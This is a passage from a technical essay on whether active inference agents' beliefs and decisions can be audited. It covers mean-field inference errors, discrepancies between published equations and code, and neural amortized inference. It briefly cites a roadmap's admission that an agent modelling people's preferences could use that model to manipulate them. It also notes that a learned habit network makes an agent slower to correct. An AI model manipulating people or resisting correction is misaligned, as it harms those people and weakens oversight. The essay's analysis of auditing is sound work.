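All three wirings give every combination of lamps the same probability, so watching for another year would not tell them apart. In each, all the lamps are on with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Watching can rule out some other wirings, such as one in which X and Z are independent and both control Y. In that case X and Z would match half the time, but they actually match 74% of the time.

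Someone who forces Y on can tell the three wirings apart:

| Wiring | Chance that X is on | Chance that Z is on |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Z → Y → X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A lamp responds only if Y controls it. If the three wirings start out equally probable and X is off while Z is on, the probability of the first wiring rises from 1/3 to 3/4. Repeating the experiment would show which wiring is correct.

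If an agent has only watched, an arrow from X to Y in its learned diagram may not mean that changing X would change Y, because the agent may have chosen the arrow's direction arbitrarily. The same caution applies to AXIOM's interaction clusters, which record what tends to occur together. If a light on the screen flashed whenever the player lost a point, the agent could put the flash and the loss in the same cluster, and the cluster alone would not show whether the flash caused the loss. Unlike an agent that only watches, AXIOM can act and see what happens, but its information term rewards it for learning about its interaction clusters, and it has no term for comparing rival structures.

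*Active inference and artificial reasoning* describes an agent that does compare them. Its version of expected free energy includes the information an action is likely to provide about which model is correct. An agent that scored actions this way would assign no value to watching the lamps again, because all three wirings predict the same thing. Forcing Y on would remove, on average, 0.14 of the 1.10 nats of uncertainty about the wiring. The paper's agent uses Bayesian model reduction to calculate such values quickly.

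In the paper's task, the agent sees three coloured balls, one at a time, and has to work out the rule for a correct choice. It knows how the rest of the game works and starts with a set of possible rules that satisfy certain symmetries. It then chooses what to look at to eliminate the wrong ones. The result is fairly easy to read because every candidate rule has a known meaning and the agent's beliefs show which ones are left. But the agent cannot discover a rule outside the set. The researchers were inspired by ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover, and they call their method only a partial solution to that challenge.

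Some agents have to distinguish situations that look the same. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) describes an agent that can learn a clone-structured model while it acts. In such a model, several hidden states, called clones, produce the same observation. Two identical white corridors could each have their own clone, and the agent would tell the corridors apart by how it reached them and where they lead. Someone reading the model would know that both clones represent a white corridor, but would have to trace the transitions to find out which one.

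That agent also uses later observations to revise its beliefs about where it was earlier. This helps it learn, but it can complicate an audit. If the agent turned left because it believed it was in the first corridor, and later concluded that it had been in the second, the revised belief would not explain the turn. A log would need to keep both the original belief and the revised one.

### Interpretability as a design requirement

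One way to deal with these problems is to restrict the structures an agent may learn. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* sets out a roadmap for agents that learn models of the world and of other agents. Da Costa and colleagues want a set of possible models broad enough to describe any natural environment and narrow enough to search. Each model should also support fast learning and action, and be interpretable, so that people can easily understand the agent's behaviour from it.

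This requirement influences their choice of parts. They propose building models from layers of discrete states and layers of continuous motion. For complicated motion, they prefer to join many simple linear pieces, as AXIOM does, because they expect that neural networks would make the model harder to interpret. A pool ball, for example, moves one way in the middle of the table and another way when it hits a cushion, so a discrete state can record which is happening while a linear formula describes the movement. This is easy to follow for one ball, but the roadmap also suggests using very fine pieces to approximate any curve. A model with thousands of pieces could satisfy the rule about parts and still be hard to interpret, and the roadmap gives no measure of interpretability that would detect this.

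*Natural Building Blocks* (November 2025) narrows the search further. Da Costa and colleagues largely fix the pattern of connections and let the software choose only four kinds of depth: how far the model extends in time, how many levels it has, how many separate factors it has, and how much it remembers about past motion. This helps readers, because they know in advance what kind of thing each part will be. But if the agent's world doesn't fit the pattern, the agent has to approximate it with parts of the wrong kind.

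The paper's progress table lists interpretability as achieved, scaling and structure learning as partly achieved, and safety demonstrations as future work. The interpretability claim is based on sparse connections and hierarchy, which may not help anyone catch a dangerous agent. The authors expect the safety demonstrations to use the agent's uncertainty, but they list uncertainty about structure among the things still missing.

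The roadmap gives structure learning a larger role in safety. Da Costa and colleagues propose that an agent should learn the world models of the people around it, including their preferences, and act to satisfy those preferences. They acknowledge that no such agents exist yet and that a competitive one could use the same knowledge to manipulate people. The agent's model of a person would be the most important part to read, and perhaps the easiest to misread. The roadmap defines a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's model of the world, and harm as its negative. A recorded "harm" value would therefore measure how improbable the person's situation was under the agent's inferred version of that model. If the inferred model captured what a patient expected instead of what the patient wanted, the agent would record unexpected good news from a doctor as harm.

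## Whether the agent's calculations follow its written model

A reader who applies Bayes' rule to an agent's tables can be wrong about what the agent believes, because the agent's software may only approximate that rule. This can happen even if the agent's states have accurate names, its tables are short and its structure is correct. It also happens in agents that use no neural network.

### One alarm and two causes

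*Probabilistic Reasoning as Information Compression by Multiple Alignment, Unification and Search* recounts a 1988 example by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which either a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. The two are competing explanations for the alarm, as rain and the sprinkler were for the wet pavement.

Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each have a prior probability of 0.1 and are independent. Either one always sets off the alarm, and nothing else does. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

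| Burglary | Earthquake | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.09 | 0.474 |
| no | yes | 0.09 | 0.474 |
| yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.053 |
| no | no | 0.81 | 0 |

The exact belief in each cause is 0.1/0.19, or 0.526. A mean-field agent could store a belief of 0.526 for each cause but would not arrive at it, because the mean-field approximation treats the causes as independent even after the alarm. These beliefs would then imply a probability of 0.474 × 0.474 = 0.22 that neither cause happened, which the alarm rules out. Variational free energy, F, includes the logarithm of the model's probability for every combination of causes that the belief allows. The model gives zero probability to neither cause having happened, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so F is infinite for this belief.

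F is finite only if the agent is certain of at least one cause. If it is certain of the burglary, the alarm is fully explained and provides no evidence about the earthquake, so the best belief in the earthquake is its prior, 0.1. F is then −ln 0.1 = 2.303, compared with 1.661 for the exact belief. Swapping the two causes gives the same F, so the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

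The choice depends on where the software starts and which belief it updates first. If both beliefs start at 0.5 and the software updates the burglary belief first, that belief rises to 1 and the earthquake belief then falls to 0.1. If it updates the earthquake belief first, the result is reversed. If it updates both at the same time, both rise to 1, then fall to 0.1, and keep alternating between those values. According to *pymdp* (2022), the paper on the software library of that name, repeated updates of this kind converge to a unique solution, but this example has two solutions.

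A better algorithm would not help. In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove that when a continuous distribution has two explanations that lie far apart on at least two variables, every best mean-field belief puts most of its weight on one explanation, and nearly all of it as the separation grows. A mean-field belief that gave weight to both would also have to give weight to combinations of the two, which the evidence excludes. They also show that when the separation is complete, a tiny change in the odds can switch the best belief from one explanation to the other. Similarly, in the alarm example, if the prior for burglary rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the exact belief in burglary rises only to 0.55, but the best mean-field belief is now certainty that there was a burglary.

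This error can change what the agent does. Suppose it can look through a camera that reliably shows whether there is a burglar. With the exact belief, the agent would expect to gain 0.69 nats of information by looking. If it is already certain of a burglary, it expects to learn nothing, so the information term in its expected free energy does not favor looking.

### Other methods on the same tables

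Belief propagation avoids this error by passing messages between neighbouring parts of the factor graph. It gives the exact belief about each variable if the graph has no loops, so it would return 0.526 for both causes. According to *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020), the models in the active inference literature have graphs without loops, so a designer who uses the mean-field approximation on one of them often has a more accurate alternative.

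*Neuronal message passing using Mean-field, Bethe, and Marginal approximations* (Parr, Markovic and colleagues, 2019) compares three methods on one model and one sequence of 15 observations. The model had two hidden variables with three values each, and the observations depended on only one of them. Belief propagation's estimate of the other variable correctly became less certain over time, while the mean-field estimate stayed confident almost to the end. The mean-field beliefs differed from the exact ones by a total of 86.1 nats, compared with 3.8 for marginal message passing, a compromise that gives less weight to neighbouring beliefs.

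All three methods misjudged the state at the same four steps, when unlikely events produced misleading observations. The mean-field method also misjudged it at four other steps, where the observations indicated the correct state. This was a single simulation, and Parr and colleagues say the differences between the methods would largely disappear if states changed in a fully predictable way. Treating beliefs as independent also causes no error for the maze rat, because it is unsure about only one variable.

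### When the code and the equations differ

The approximation described in a paper may differ from the one its software uses. In 2020, Da Costa and colleagues used a mean-field approximation in their equations, partly for teaching purposes, but noted that the latest software used a marginal approximation.

Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, found several differences of this kind when they rebuilt the models behind the Pong agent. They translated the original code, from the MATLAB package SPM, into Python. Friston, who led the work on the original models, is a co-author. The published equations and the code use the same tables but update beliefs differently. When the agent is unsure of a probability, the equations average its logarithm over the possible values, while the code takes the logarithm of its average.

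Suppose an agent sees one of two possible observations and has to decide which of two equally likely states produced it. In state 1 it has a count of one for each observation, and in state 2 a count of ten for each:

| | State 1, counts (1, 1) | State 2, counts (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the average probability | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Average of the log probability | −1.000 | −0.719 |
| Belief under the code's rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |
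| Belief under the equations' rule | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With counts of (1, 1), the agent treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The equations' rule averages the logarithms of these probabilities, and the very negative logarithms of values near 0 pull the average down. The rule therefore counts against states that the agent knows little about. For a single observation, the code's rule gives the exact Bayesian answer, so the software is more accurate here than the equations. Someone relying on the equations would think that the agent leaned towards state 2 when it did not. The two rules give closer results as the agent gains experience, and with counts of (100, 100) and (1,000, 1,000) they agree to within 0.001.

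The difference is much larger in the alarm example, even though the agent knows every probability. If there was no burglary, the probability of the alarm is 1 with an earthquake and 0 without one. The average of the logarithms is then minus infinity unless the agent is certain of the earthquake, so the mean-field agent has to be certain of one cause. The code's rule evaluates all four combinations of the causes together before it stores a separate belief about each cause, so it gives each a probability of 0.526.

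Another difference is that the equations use later observations to revise beliefs about earlier states, as the agent in the two white corridors did, while the code predicts the current state and corrects that prediction with the current observation. The belief the code computes is therefore the one the agent acted on, although the software has an option to revise it afterwards.

The software also departs from the equations when it builds the model. It assigns each moment to a single pattern and passes that pattern up to the next level as certain, although the equations allow for uncertainty. Zaghw and colleagues did not measure how often any of these differences changes an agent's actions, and they expect the two rules to nearly agree when the agent has clear beliefs and plenty of data. But their work shows that careful readers of the original paper could have predicted the agent's beliefs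 incorrectly.

### What else changes behaviour

Even with exact tables and careful updates, an agent's behaviour depends on the quantity it minimises when it plans. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) compared five planners that used the same model and preferences but minimised different quantities.

In one task, RockSample, the agent moves around a small grid with three rocks, each equally likely to be good or bad. It gains 2 points for collecting a good rock, loses 3 for a bad one, and gains 1 for leaving. Collecting an unchecked rock therefore loses half a point on average, but the agent can check a rock first. The planner that used the full expected free energy checked the rocks, collected 98.7% of the good ones and averaged 4.01 points. The other four planners always walked straight to the exit and scored 1.

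One of those four was an earlier active inference planner. It scored actions higher for making later observations clearer, but not for what a single check would reveal about a rock. Another task was to cross a frozen lake with hidden holes, where a scan made all later observations clearer. This planner succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the full version and 51.9% for ordinary inference. Someone who had read the tables and watched both active inference planners cross the lake would have had no reason to expect them to behave differently around the rocks.

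Small settings can matter too. In Nuijten and colleagues' frozen lake tests, one planner's calculations settled in 80% of runs when each update took a small step and in none when the steps were larger. A tutorial for pymdp creates five agents with the same starting tables and varies only a number called alpha, which controls how closely an agent's actions follow its plan scores. When alpha is zero, the agent acts at random. The tutorial also switches off the preference term, so these agents would ignore any preferences written in table C.

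Designers may not know which settings they have chosen. Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026), in *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, tested three general-purpose inference packages on a model with one unknown number, where the approximation could in principle match the exact answer. With default settings, PyMC's estimate of the standard deviation was off by about 5%, and millions of further steps did not correct it. Changing either the optimiser or the number of random samples per step removed the bias. The other two packages did well on this test, but one of them, TensorFlow Probability, could return meaningless numbers without a warning if the user had not allowed for a variable's limits, such as having to be positive.

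### Is rationality guaranteed?

These results bear on the advocates' claim that an agent's mistakes come from its beliefs, preferences or model and never from its decision mechanism. Wilson and colleagues conclude that "rationality is guaranteed given the agent's generative model". They also accept that this rationality is bounded, because the agent minimises a manageable approximation instead of calculating exact posteriors.

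If "rational" means following Bayes' rule from the model, the alarm agent is a counterexample. Its tables are correct, yet it is certain of a burglary that has a probability of 0.526. If "rational" means doing as well as the approximation allows, the claim is more plausible, but then nobody can work out the agent's beliefs from the model alone. Even this weaker claim requires the software to find the best approximation, which an agent that updates both causes at once never does.

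An advocate could fairly classify the agent's certainty about the burglary as a mistaken belief, which is already on the list of possible causes, but an engineer looking for the source of the mistake would find nothing wrong in the tables. In their discussion of psychiatric disorders, Parr and colleagues, who include Friston, draw a more useful distinction between sound inference with a poor model and "broken inferential machinery". The alarm agent's problem is closer to the second, and the repair is to change the inference method.

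The advocates' best reply is that the approximate belief can also be inspected. For example, pymdp stores the agent's belief about each hidden factor in an array. The update rule is also short, fitting on a single line of Python for a model with one hidden factor, so a programmer can check it against the mathematics, which nobody can do with the weights of a trained neural network. This reply is largely right, but it changes the claim, since the reader must now inspect the program as well as the model.

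An auditor also needs to check the stored belief. A log that gives burglary a probability of 1 and earthquake 0.1 looks like an ordinary confident conclusion. In a small model, the auditor can calculate the exact answer and see that the confidence is false. This may be impossible in a large model, which is usually why the designer used an approximation. *Mean-field Variational Bayes for Sparse Probit Regression* (2026) suggests running the calculation from several starting points and keeping the best result. The two results for the alarm are equally good, so the auditor could not choose between them this way, but their disagreement would be a warning that the agent's certainty came from the approximation method.

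### What an auditor needs

An auditor who had only the alarm agent's tables would conclude that the agent gave burglary a probability of 0.526. The inference code would show that the agent had to be certain of one cause, and the settings, including the starting values and the order of updates, would show which one. A log would confirm what the agent believed when the alarm went off, but the log alone would not show that a different starting value would have led the agent to attribute the alarm to the earthquake. An auditor therefore needs the model, the inference code, the settings and the logged beliefs.

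The settings should include the software version, the random seed and any terms the designer switched off. The log should include the observations, because whether a variable matters can depend on them. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) points out that nobody can tell from the graph alone whether a variable matters to the best explanation.

Zaghw and colleagues' tests show how an auditor could use these materials. The team stopped the MATLAB and Python programs at the same named points and compared the stored variables, most of which had to agree to about one part in ten million. They also made both programs use the same random numbers. If two results differed, they could start looking for the cause from the last point where the programs agreed. The translation passed, although Python's own method of grouping variables reproduced only 51 of 58 groups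 in the Pong-like game. Passing shows that the two programs do the same calculation, including any approximations they share. To check whether that calculation follows the written model, an auditor also has to run the code on cases small enough to solve exactly, such as the alarm.

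## What remains readable when neural networks do the inference

The agents in the previous section calculated each belief afresh, using update rules short enough for a programmer to check. This is slow when the observations are camera images, so designers often train a neural network to output the belief in one pass. Researchers call this amortized inference because the work of training is spread over all later uses. In deep active inference, neural networks also supply parts of the model or choose the actions.

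### How a network learns to infer

A designer can train the network by minimising variational free energy, F, averaged over many observations:

choose weights *w* to minimise the average over o of F(q_w(s | o))

The maze rat minimised F for one observation at a time. The network uses the same weights for every observation, so adjusting them to improve its belief about one image can worsen its belief about another.

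Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, use a different objective. Their software repeatedly draws a state from the model's prior and simulates the observations it would produce. It then adjusts the weights to raise the log probability that the network gives to the true state:

choose *w* to maximise the average over simulated (s, o) of ln q_w(s | o)

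The two objectives can produce different beliefs from the same model. Suppose a network receives the burglar alarm as input and outputs a separate probability for each cause. Under the first objective, its best output is certainty about one cause, like the mean-field agent's. Under Ko and Domke's objective, its best output is 0.526 for each. Those probabilities are exactly right, but two separate numbers cannot express that at least one cause must have occurred. An inspector who sees a confident belief therefore needs to know which objective the designers used to train the network.

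The total error has two sources. Let q_best be the best belief that the network's type of output can express. Then

F(q_network) − surprise = [F(q_best) − surprise] + [F(q_network) − F(q_best)]

The first bracket measures what the chosen family of beliefs cannot express, and the second measures what the network has failed to learn. In the alarm example, the best belief with independent causes has F = 2.303 and the surprise is 1.661, so restricting beliefs to this family adds 0.642 nats to F. If the network gives the burglary a probability of 1, as that best belief does, but gives the earthquake 0.3 instead of 0.1, this raises F by another 0.154 nats. More training could remove the 0.154 nats, but removing the 0.642 would require a richer kind of output.

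Ko and Domke's network shows how large the second error can get. It outputs a Gaussian belief and was trained on problems with up to 256 observations. Its 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 87.5% of the time on problems like those in training, and 91% of the time in a separate test with up to 400 observations. With up to 1,024 observations, the figure fell to 57%. Exact beliefs usually get closer to a Gaussian as data accumulate, so the error probably comes from the network rather than the Gaussian family. An inspector could not have detected it from the printed mean and variance.

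### Four places for a network

A network can take over different parts of an agent, and an inspector loses something different each time:

| Job | In an explicit agent | With a network | What an inspector loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring states | Bayes' rule or a short update rule | an encoder turns an observation into a belief | the steps from evidence to belief |
| Predicting observations and transitions | tables A and B | a decoder predicts observations and a transition network predicts the next state | the entries that show what a state means and what an action does |
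| Stating preferences | table C | a network scores outcomes, or a critic network scores whole actions | the separate value of each outcome |
| Choosing actions | a comparison of plans by expected free energy, G | a habit or policy network outputs action probabilities | the plans and the reason for preferring one |

An encoder reduces readability the least if everything else stays explicit. The belief it outputs still refers to named states, and someone can check it against the model's tables.

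A decoder hurts readability more, because it replaces table A, which readers need to find out what a state stands for. Instead, they have to change one coordinate of the state at a time and look at the resulting images. For a state with ten coordinates, trying five values of each takes 50 images, but these show only what happens near one starting point. Trying every combination would take almost ten million. Readers can still see how certain the agent is from a printout such as "coordinate 7: mean 0.31, variance 0.02", but they can't tell from it what coordinate 7 represents.

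Designers set the preferences by hand in all the agents described below, but a critic network can still hide them. The rat's best plan had G = −2.293, the negative of the sum of 1.6 for preferred outcomes and 0.693 for information. A critic would output only −2.293, and nobody could tell from that number how much of the plan's value came from the cheese and how much from information.

If a network chooses the action directly, any plan scores that an inspector calculates afterwards may be only a post-hoc explanation.

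### An agent with a learned habit

*Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent with networks in three of these four places. Its images come from dSprites, a dataset of squares, ellipses and hearts with known size, angle and position. The agent moves one shape at a time and gets a reward that depends on the shape and where it crosses the bottom edge.

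An encoder turns the image into a belief with ten coordinates, each with a mean and a variance. A transition network predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a decoder predicts the image. To plan, the agent uses Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures, scores them by expected free energy, and concentrates on the promising ones. The agent then samples an action with probability proportional to how often the search tried it. A habit network learns to copy the executed actions, so that it can suggest one without search.

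All four networks learn by reducing a free energy with three terms, where D is the distance between two distributions:

F = −(log probability of the image under the decoder) + D(encoder's belief ‖ transition network's prediction) + D(habit ‖ planner's choice)

Fountas and colleagues report that their agents "automatically create disentangled representations", in which each coordinate should track one feature of the image. They measured this with total correlation, which is zero when the coordinates are statistically independent. Agents with the full method scored better than a reward-maximising agent, an agent without one component of the method, and a simple network trained only to reproduce images. This is good evidence that the coordinates are more independent, but the rotated mixtures of cup position and lamp brightness were also independent, and no ordinary word described them. A better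 test on dSprites would compare each coordinate with the true shape, size, angle and position.

For that comparison, Fountas and colleagues removed a precision factor, ω, which they liken to attention. It divides the variance of the transition network's predictions, and it is high when the habit network agrees with the planner. If the two disagree and ω falls from 1 to 0.5, the variance of the predicted state doubles, although the agent has learned nothing new about the world. A reader could easily mistake the larger variance for uncertainty about where the shape will go.

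The habit network also makes the agent harder to correct. Suppose an owner changes the preferences so that squares should go to the right instead of the left. The planner uses the new preferences at once, but the habit network keeps outputting "left" until it has learned from enough new actions. Until then, it can also misdirect the planner's search, which uses the habit network's output to decide which futures to explore. Designers still have a strong incentive to rely on habits, because training took Fountas and colleagues 10 hours per agent when the agent acted from habit or looked one step ahead, and about four days with the full search.

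### Taking a deep agent apart

Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, call this agent the most ambitious and complete of its kind, but argue that nobody had yet published a fully complete one. They built their own one network at a time to find out which parts mattered. In their version of the dSprites task, the agent has to move squares to the bottom-left corner and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps:

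| Agent | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | encoder and decoder; acts at random | total reward about −7,000 |
| Hidden Markov model | adds a transition network; acts at random | total reward about −7,000 |
| Critic agent, expected free energy | adds a critic that scores actions | did not solve the task |
| Critic agent, reward only | the same networks | solved it with two of three ways of choosing actions |
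| Deep Q-network | a standard reinforcement learning agent that predicts reward | total reward about 50,000 |

The critic agent was tested with five different scores for its critic to predict. Four included some version of the information term, and the agent failed the task with each of them. The full deep active inference agent adds a policy network to the critic agent. Across both designs, only agents that maximised reward solved the task.

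To find out why, Champion and colleagues compared the layers of the two critic agents using centred kernel alignment, a measure that is 1 if two layers arrange the same images in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Most layers were very similar, except the critic's last layer, which was learning a different score in each agent, and the layers that output variances in the encoder and transition networks. The reward-maximising agent's transition network gave its predictions low variance, while the other agent's did so only for the action "down".

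The formula for G may explain this. In the rat's version, learning something lowers G and makes a plan more attractive. In Champion and colleagues' main version, the "epistemic value" term is the distance between what the transition network predicted and what the encoder inferred from the next image. A larger distance raises G, so the term favors actions whose results the agent can predict. By always moving down, the agent became very good at predicting the result of moving down. The average reward for this was zero, while the other actions had negative expected rewards, so it had no reason to stop. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right form of this term for deep agents is still an open question.

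This result partly supports the advocates of readable models, because the researchers found the probable cause from a written formula and the variances attached to four named actions, without needing to know what any coordinate of the state meant. But they could have found the symptom more easily by counting the agent's moves. The comparison of layers also provides little evidence of what the coordinates mean, because rotating all the coordinates of a layer leaves its score unchanged. Two layers could score 1 even if coordinate 3 tracked position in one and a mixture of size and angle in the other.

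The earlier agent used tree search and a different information term, so the failure doesn't refute its results. Fountas and colleagues reported that their agents collected about as much reward as a reward-maximising agent, and said it was unclear whether the full method has any advantage when reward is the only goal.

### A factory controller and a falling ball

More recent agents differ widely in how much of them people can read. *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025) describes an agent that switches machines on and off in a simulated car factory to save energy without losing much production. Single observations are mostly noise, and performance becomes visible only over about eight hours, which can include thousands of actions.

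Their agent usually predicts 300 steps ahead in a single jump. Its transition network takes the current state and a summary of the policy network, and outputs the predicted later state. The software then calculates how changing the policy network's weights would affect expected free energy, and adjusts the weights to lower it. In a simulated month, the agent saved 12.5% of the energy and lost 2.6% of production. The closest deep Q-network saved 9.9% and lost 3.3%, while more cautious ones lost less production but saved less energy.

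An inspector can read this agent's preferences, because the designers wrote a formula that scores energy use and production from 0 to 1. But the model has no states between now and step 300, so nobody can look up what the agent expects at step 150. Although the agent is built around a generative model, its policy network chooses each action from the current observation, without using the encoder's belief. Changing the current belief while keeping the observation the same would therefore not change the next action. Beliefs influence the choice only through training, when they shape the policy network's weights. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues claim only that active inference can offer "some interpretability".

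Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) keep much more of the agent explicit in *JAXbounce*, a game in which the agent moves a bat to catch a falling ball. The agent has a Gaussian belief about a state made up of 15 numbers with physical meanings, such as the ball's position and velocity. It also has written equations of motion and a written preference for a collision between bat and ball. In the version that plays from images, the only network is a small encoder, trained on 30,000 labelled images to output four named quantities: the ball's height, its sideways position, the bat's position and a collision signal.

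These names have clear meanings because people supplied the correct values during training. The values can still be wrong. The training images had slight noise, and the researchers tested the agent with stronger noise of the same kinds. These are the shares of balls it caught with images of 32 × 32 pixels:

| Image | Ball falls straight at a constant speed | Straight, unknown speed | At an angle, unknown speed |
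|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Strong random noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 5% black and white specks | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

With 30 trials per condition, the small differences mean little, but the drop in the last row is large. A log from a failed trial would show a clearly labelled position for the ball, which could be wrong. The agent also had a setting for how noisy it believed its observations were, and in this experiment it started out assuming almost no noise. An auditor could easily find that setting, but would need to know how the encoder performs on speckled images to recognise the assumption as a mistake.

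The explicit parts also let an auditor check the agent's belief about the ball. The game's software can draw the image that any state would produce, so the auditor could draw the ball where the agent believes it is and compare the result with what the agent saw. No similar check would reveal what an unnamed coordinate in the factory agent means.

### What advocates concede

Some of the strongest supporters of readable models accept that neural networks weaken their case. Da Costa and colleagues, in their roadmap for agents that learn their own structure, say that every layer of a standard active inference model is interpretable except those that use neural networks to represent complicated relationships. Paul and colleagues, whose agent mixed planning with learned actions, say that agents scaled up with neural networks "have limited explainability", especially under uncertainty, and give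 the agent by Fountas and colleagues as an example. Friston co-wrote both the Fountas paper and the roadmap, so the two papers don't come from rival camps.

The concession matters because it excludes many of the agents that handle images or large continuous problems. AXIOM is an exception, but it learned games whose objects had single colours and moved smoothly. The concession may also be too broad, because the preferences, equations of motion and beliefs of an agent like the one in JAXbounce remain readable even though a network supplies its observations.

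### Keeping the model explicit

Advocates' best reply is to propose using neural networks only for inference. People would read the model, a network would calculate the beliefs quickly, and software would check those beliefs against the model.

An ordinary encoder learns to infer under one particular model, so its inferences don't change when someone edits that model. Suppose the rat's encoder was trained with the card's reliability set to 90% in table A, and the owner then corrects that figure to 60%. When the card points left, the encoder would still output 0.9 for "cheese on the left", although the correct belief is now 0.6. The rat would act on the outdated belief even though people reading table A would see the corrected figure.

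Ko and Domke's network avoids this problem because it takes the model as an input. The model is a list of factors, each with a type and some numbers, such as "Gaussian prior, mean 0, scale 1". The network turns each factor into a set of numbers, adjusts each set based on the others, adds them up, and converts the total into a Gaussian belief. If someone edits the list, the network uses the edited version to compute its next belief, without retraining. For a type of factor that wasn't in the network's training, designers have to train a small extra part, which took about five hours on a graphics processor in one test.

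The network's answer is only a first estimate. Importance sampling can then correct it using the written model:

1. Draw many states from the network's belief.
2. Give each one a weight equal to its probability under the model, including the observations, divided by its probability under the network's belief.
3. Rescale the weights to sum to one, and use the weighted states as the new belief.

Suppose the card is 90% reliable and points left, but the rat's network gives "left" a probability of 0.8. Of 1,000 draws from the network, about 800 are "left", each weighted 0.45/0.8 = 0.5625, and about 200 are "right", each weighted 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The total weights are 450 and 50, which give the correct probabilities of 0.9 for "left" and 0.1 for "right".

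On 12 real datasets, Ko and Domke's corrected beliefs were more accurate than those of every competing method at the largest numbers of draws tested. The correction used up to 500 million draws per problem, which took 2 to 10 seconds on a graphics processor. A single uncorrected answer took about 15 milliseconds on their simulated problems.

The correction can fail without warning. Suppose that when the burglar alarm sounds, a network outputs a probability of 1 for burglary and 0.1 for earthquake, like the mean-field agent. Every draw then includes a burglary, and the weights are 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 for "burglary alone" and 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 for "both". Auditors often treat very unequal weights as a sign that the network's belief is poor, but these are equal. The corrected belief still gives burglary a probability of 1, because no draw contains an earthquake alone. Ko and Domke's training objective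 reduces this risk by heavily penalising a network that gives the true state a very low probability, but it cannot rule the problem out for inputs unlike those in training.

Passing the check also doesn't make a model readable, and the check is useful to a reader only if people can understand the model it uses. Software could apply the same correction to the agent built by Fountas and colleagues, since its decoder and transition network supply the probabilities needed to compute the weights. If the agent passed, an auditor would know that its encoder agreed with the other networks, but not what any of the ten coordinates stood for.

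### Readable theories and a network that answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same division on a much larger scale. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals, so it isn't an active inference agent. One part would generate theories that people can read, each with a probability. The other, a neural network called the inference machine, would use these theories to answer questions.

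They compare this with Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The comparison also shows a limit of readable models, since someone who has read the rules knows which moves are legal but can't predict which one a strong program will play. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own system. They expect its theories to be interpretable, but say that its quick answers to particular questions "will generally remain uninterpretable". A user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations.

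They argue that more computing power would bring the network's answers closer to the correct probabilities, because software can generate unlimited practice questions from the theories. But no finite amount of training guarantees that the network has found every good explanation. They compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. To reduce the risk, they would start the system with all existing human theories and have it estimate how far off its answers might be. For example, if a safety filter blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, it should also block one whose chance of harm is estimated at 0.6% with a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points.

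The network could also influence which theories people get to read. The system may have to use the network to work out how well a theory fits the data. If a theory is hard to calculate with, the network will tend to underestimate its fit and so give it too low a probability. Bengio and colleagues see this as an advantage because it favours practical theories, as chemistry is more practical than quantum physics for large molecules. But it also means that the probabilities an auditor sees attached to readable theories can contain errors from an unreadable network. Nobody has yet tested the proposal at this scale, and researchers have used the methods it relies on only for short theories in narrow fields.

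### When a check is affordable

Checking a belief often takes much less computation than finding one. Multiplying a few entries in the written model gives the joint probability of any particular state and observation, while exact inference may require adding up billions of such products. If the model has only a few thousand joint states, software can calculate the exact answer without sampling.

For larger models, the computation required depends on how close the network's belief is to the right one, and small errors multiply. Suppose the network is slightly wrong about each coordinate of the state, so that unequal weights waste 9% of the draws per coordinate. With ten independent coordinates, a million draws are as useful as about 389,000 draws from the right belief. With 100, they are as useful as about 80. Ko and Domke found a milder version of this effect. They had trained their network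 on up to 16 coordinates, and when they tested it on up to 32, the correction reduced one overall measure of error only from 0.031 to 0.024. A slower sampling method reached 0.012, but took about 300 seconds instead of a quarter of a second. When they increased only the number of observations, the correction reduced the error from 0.027 to 0.0013.

Their network also works only on problems where one fixed set of unknowns explains all the observations. An active inference agent's hidden states change over time, so designers would have to extend the method before the agent could use it in full.

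Whether an auditor can check an agent's beliefs also depends on the time available. A JAXbounce trial has 150 steps and lasts two and a half seconds. If checking one belief took 10 seconds, checking all 150 would take 25 minutes, which is reasonable after an accident but far too slow while the ball is falling.

Planning would take much longer to check. At each step, the agent imagines 300 plans of 100 steps, so one trial involves 4.5 million predicted beliefs. If a network supplied them all, checking each for 10 seconds would take almost a year and a half. An auditor could check a random thousand in under three hours and would almost certainly find a fault that affected 1% of all the predictions. The auditor would probably miss a fault in a single prediction, even if that prediction had determined where the bat went.

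## Whether the agent can explain itself in words

An agent that could accurately report its own reasons would spare auditors much of this checking. Albarracin and colleagues make this their second argument for active inference. They propose agents that can access their own beliefs and decisions and describe them to people who would not read a table of probabilities.

### A model that observes itself

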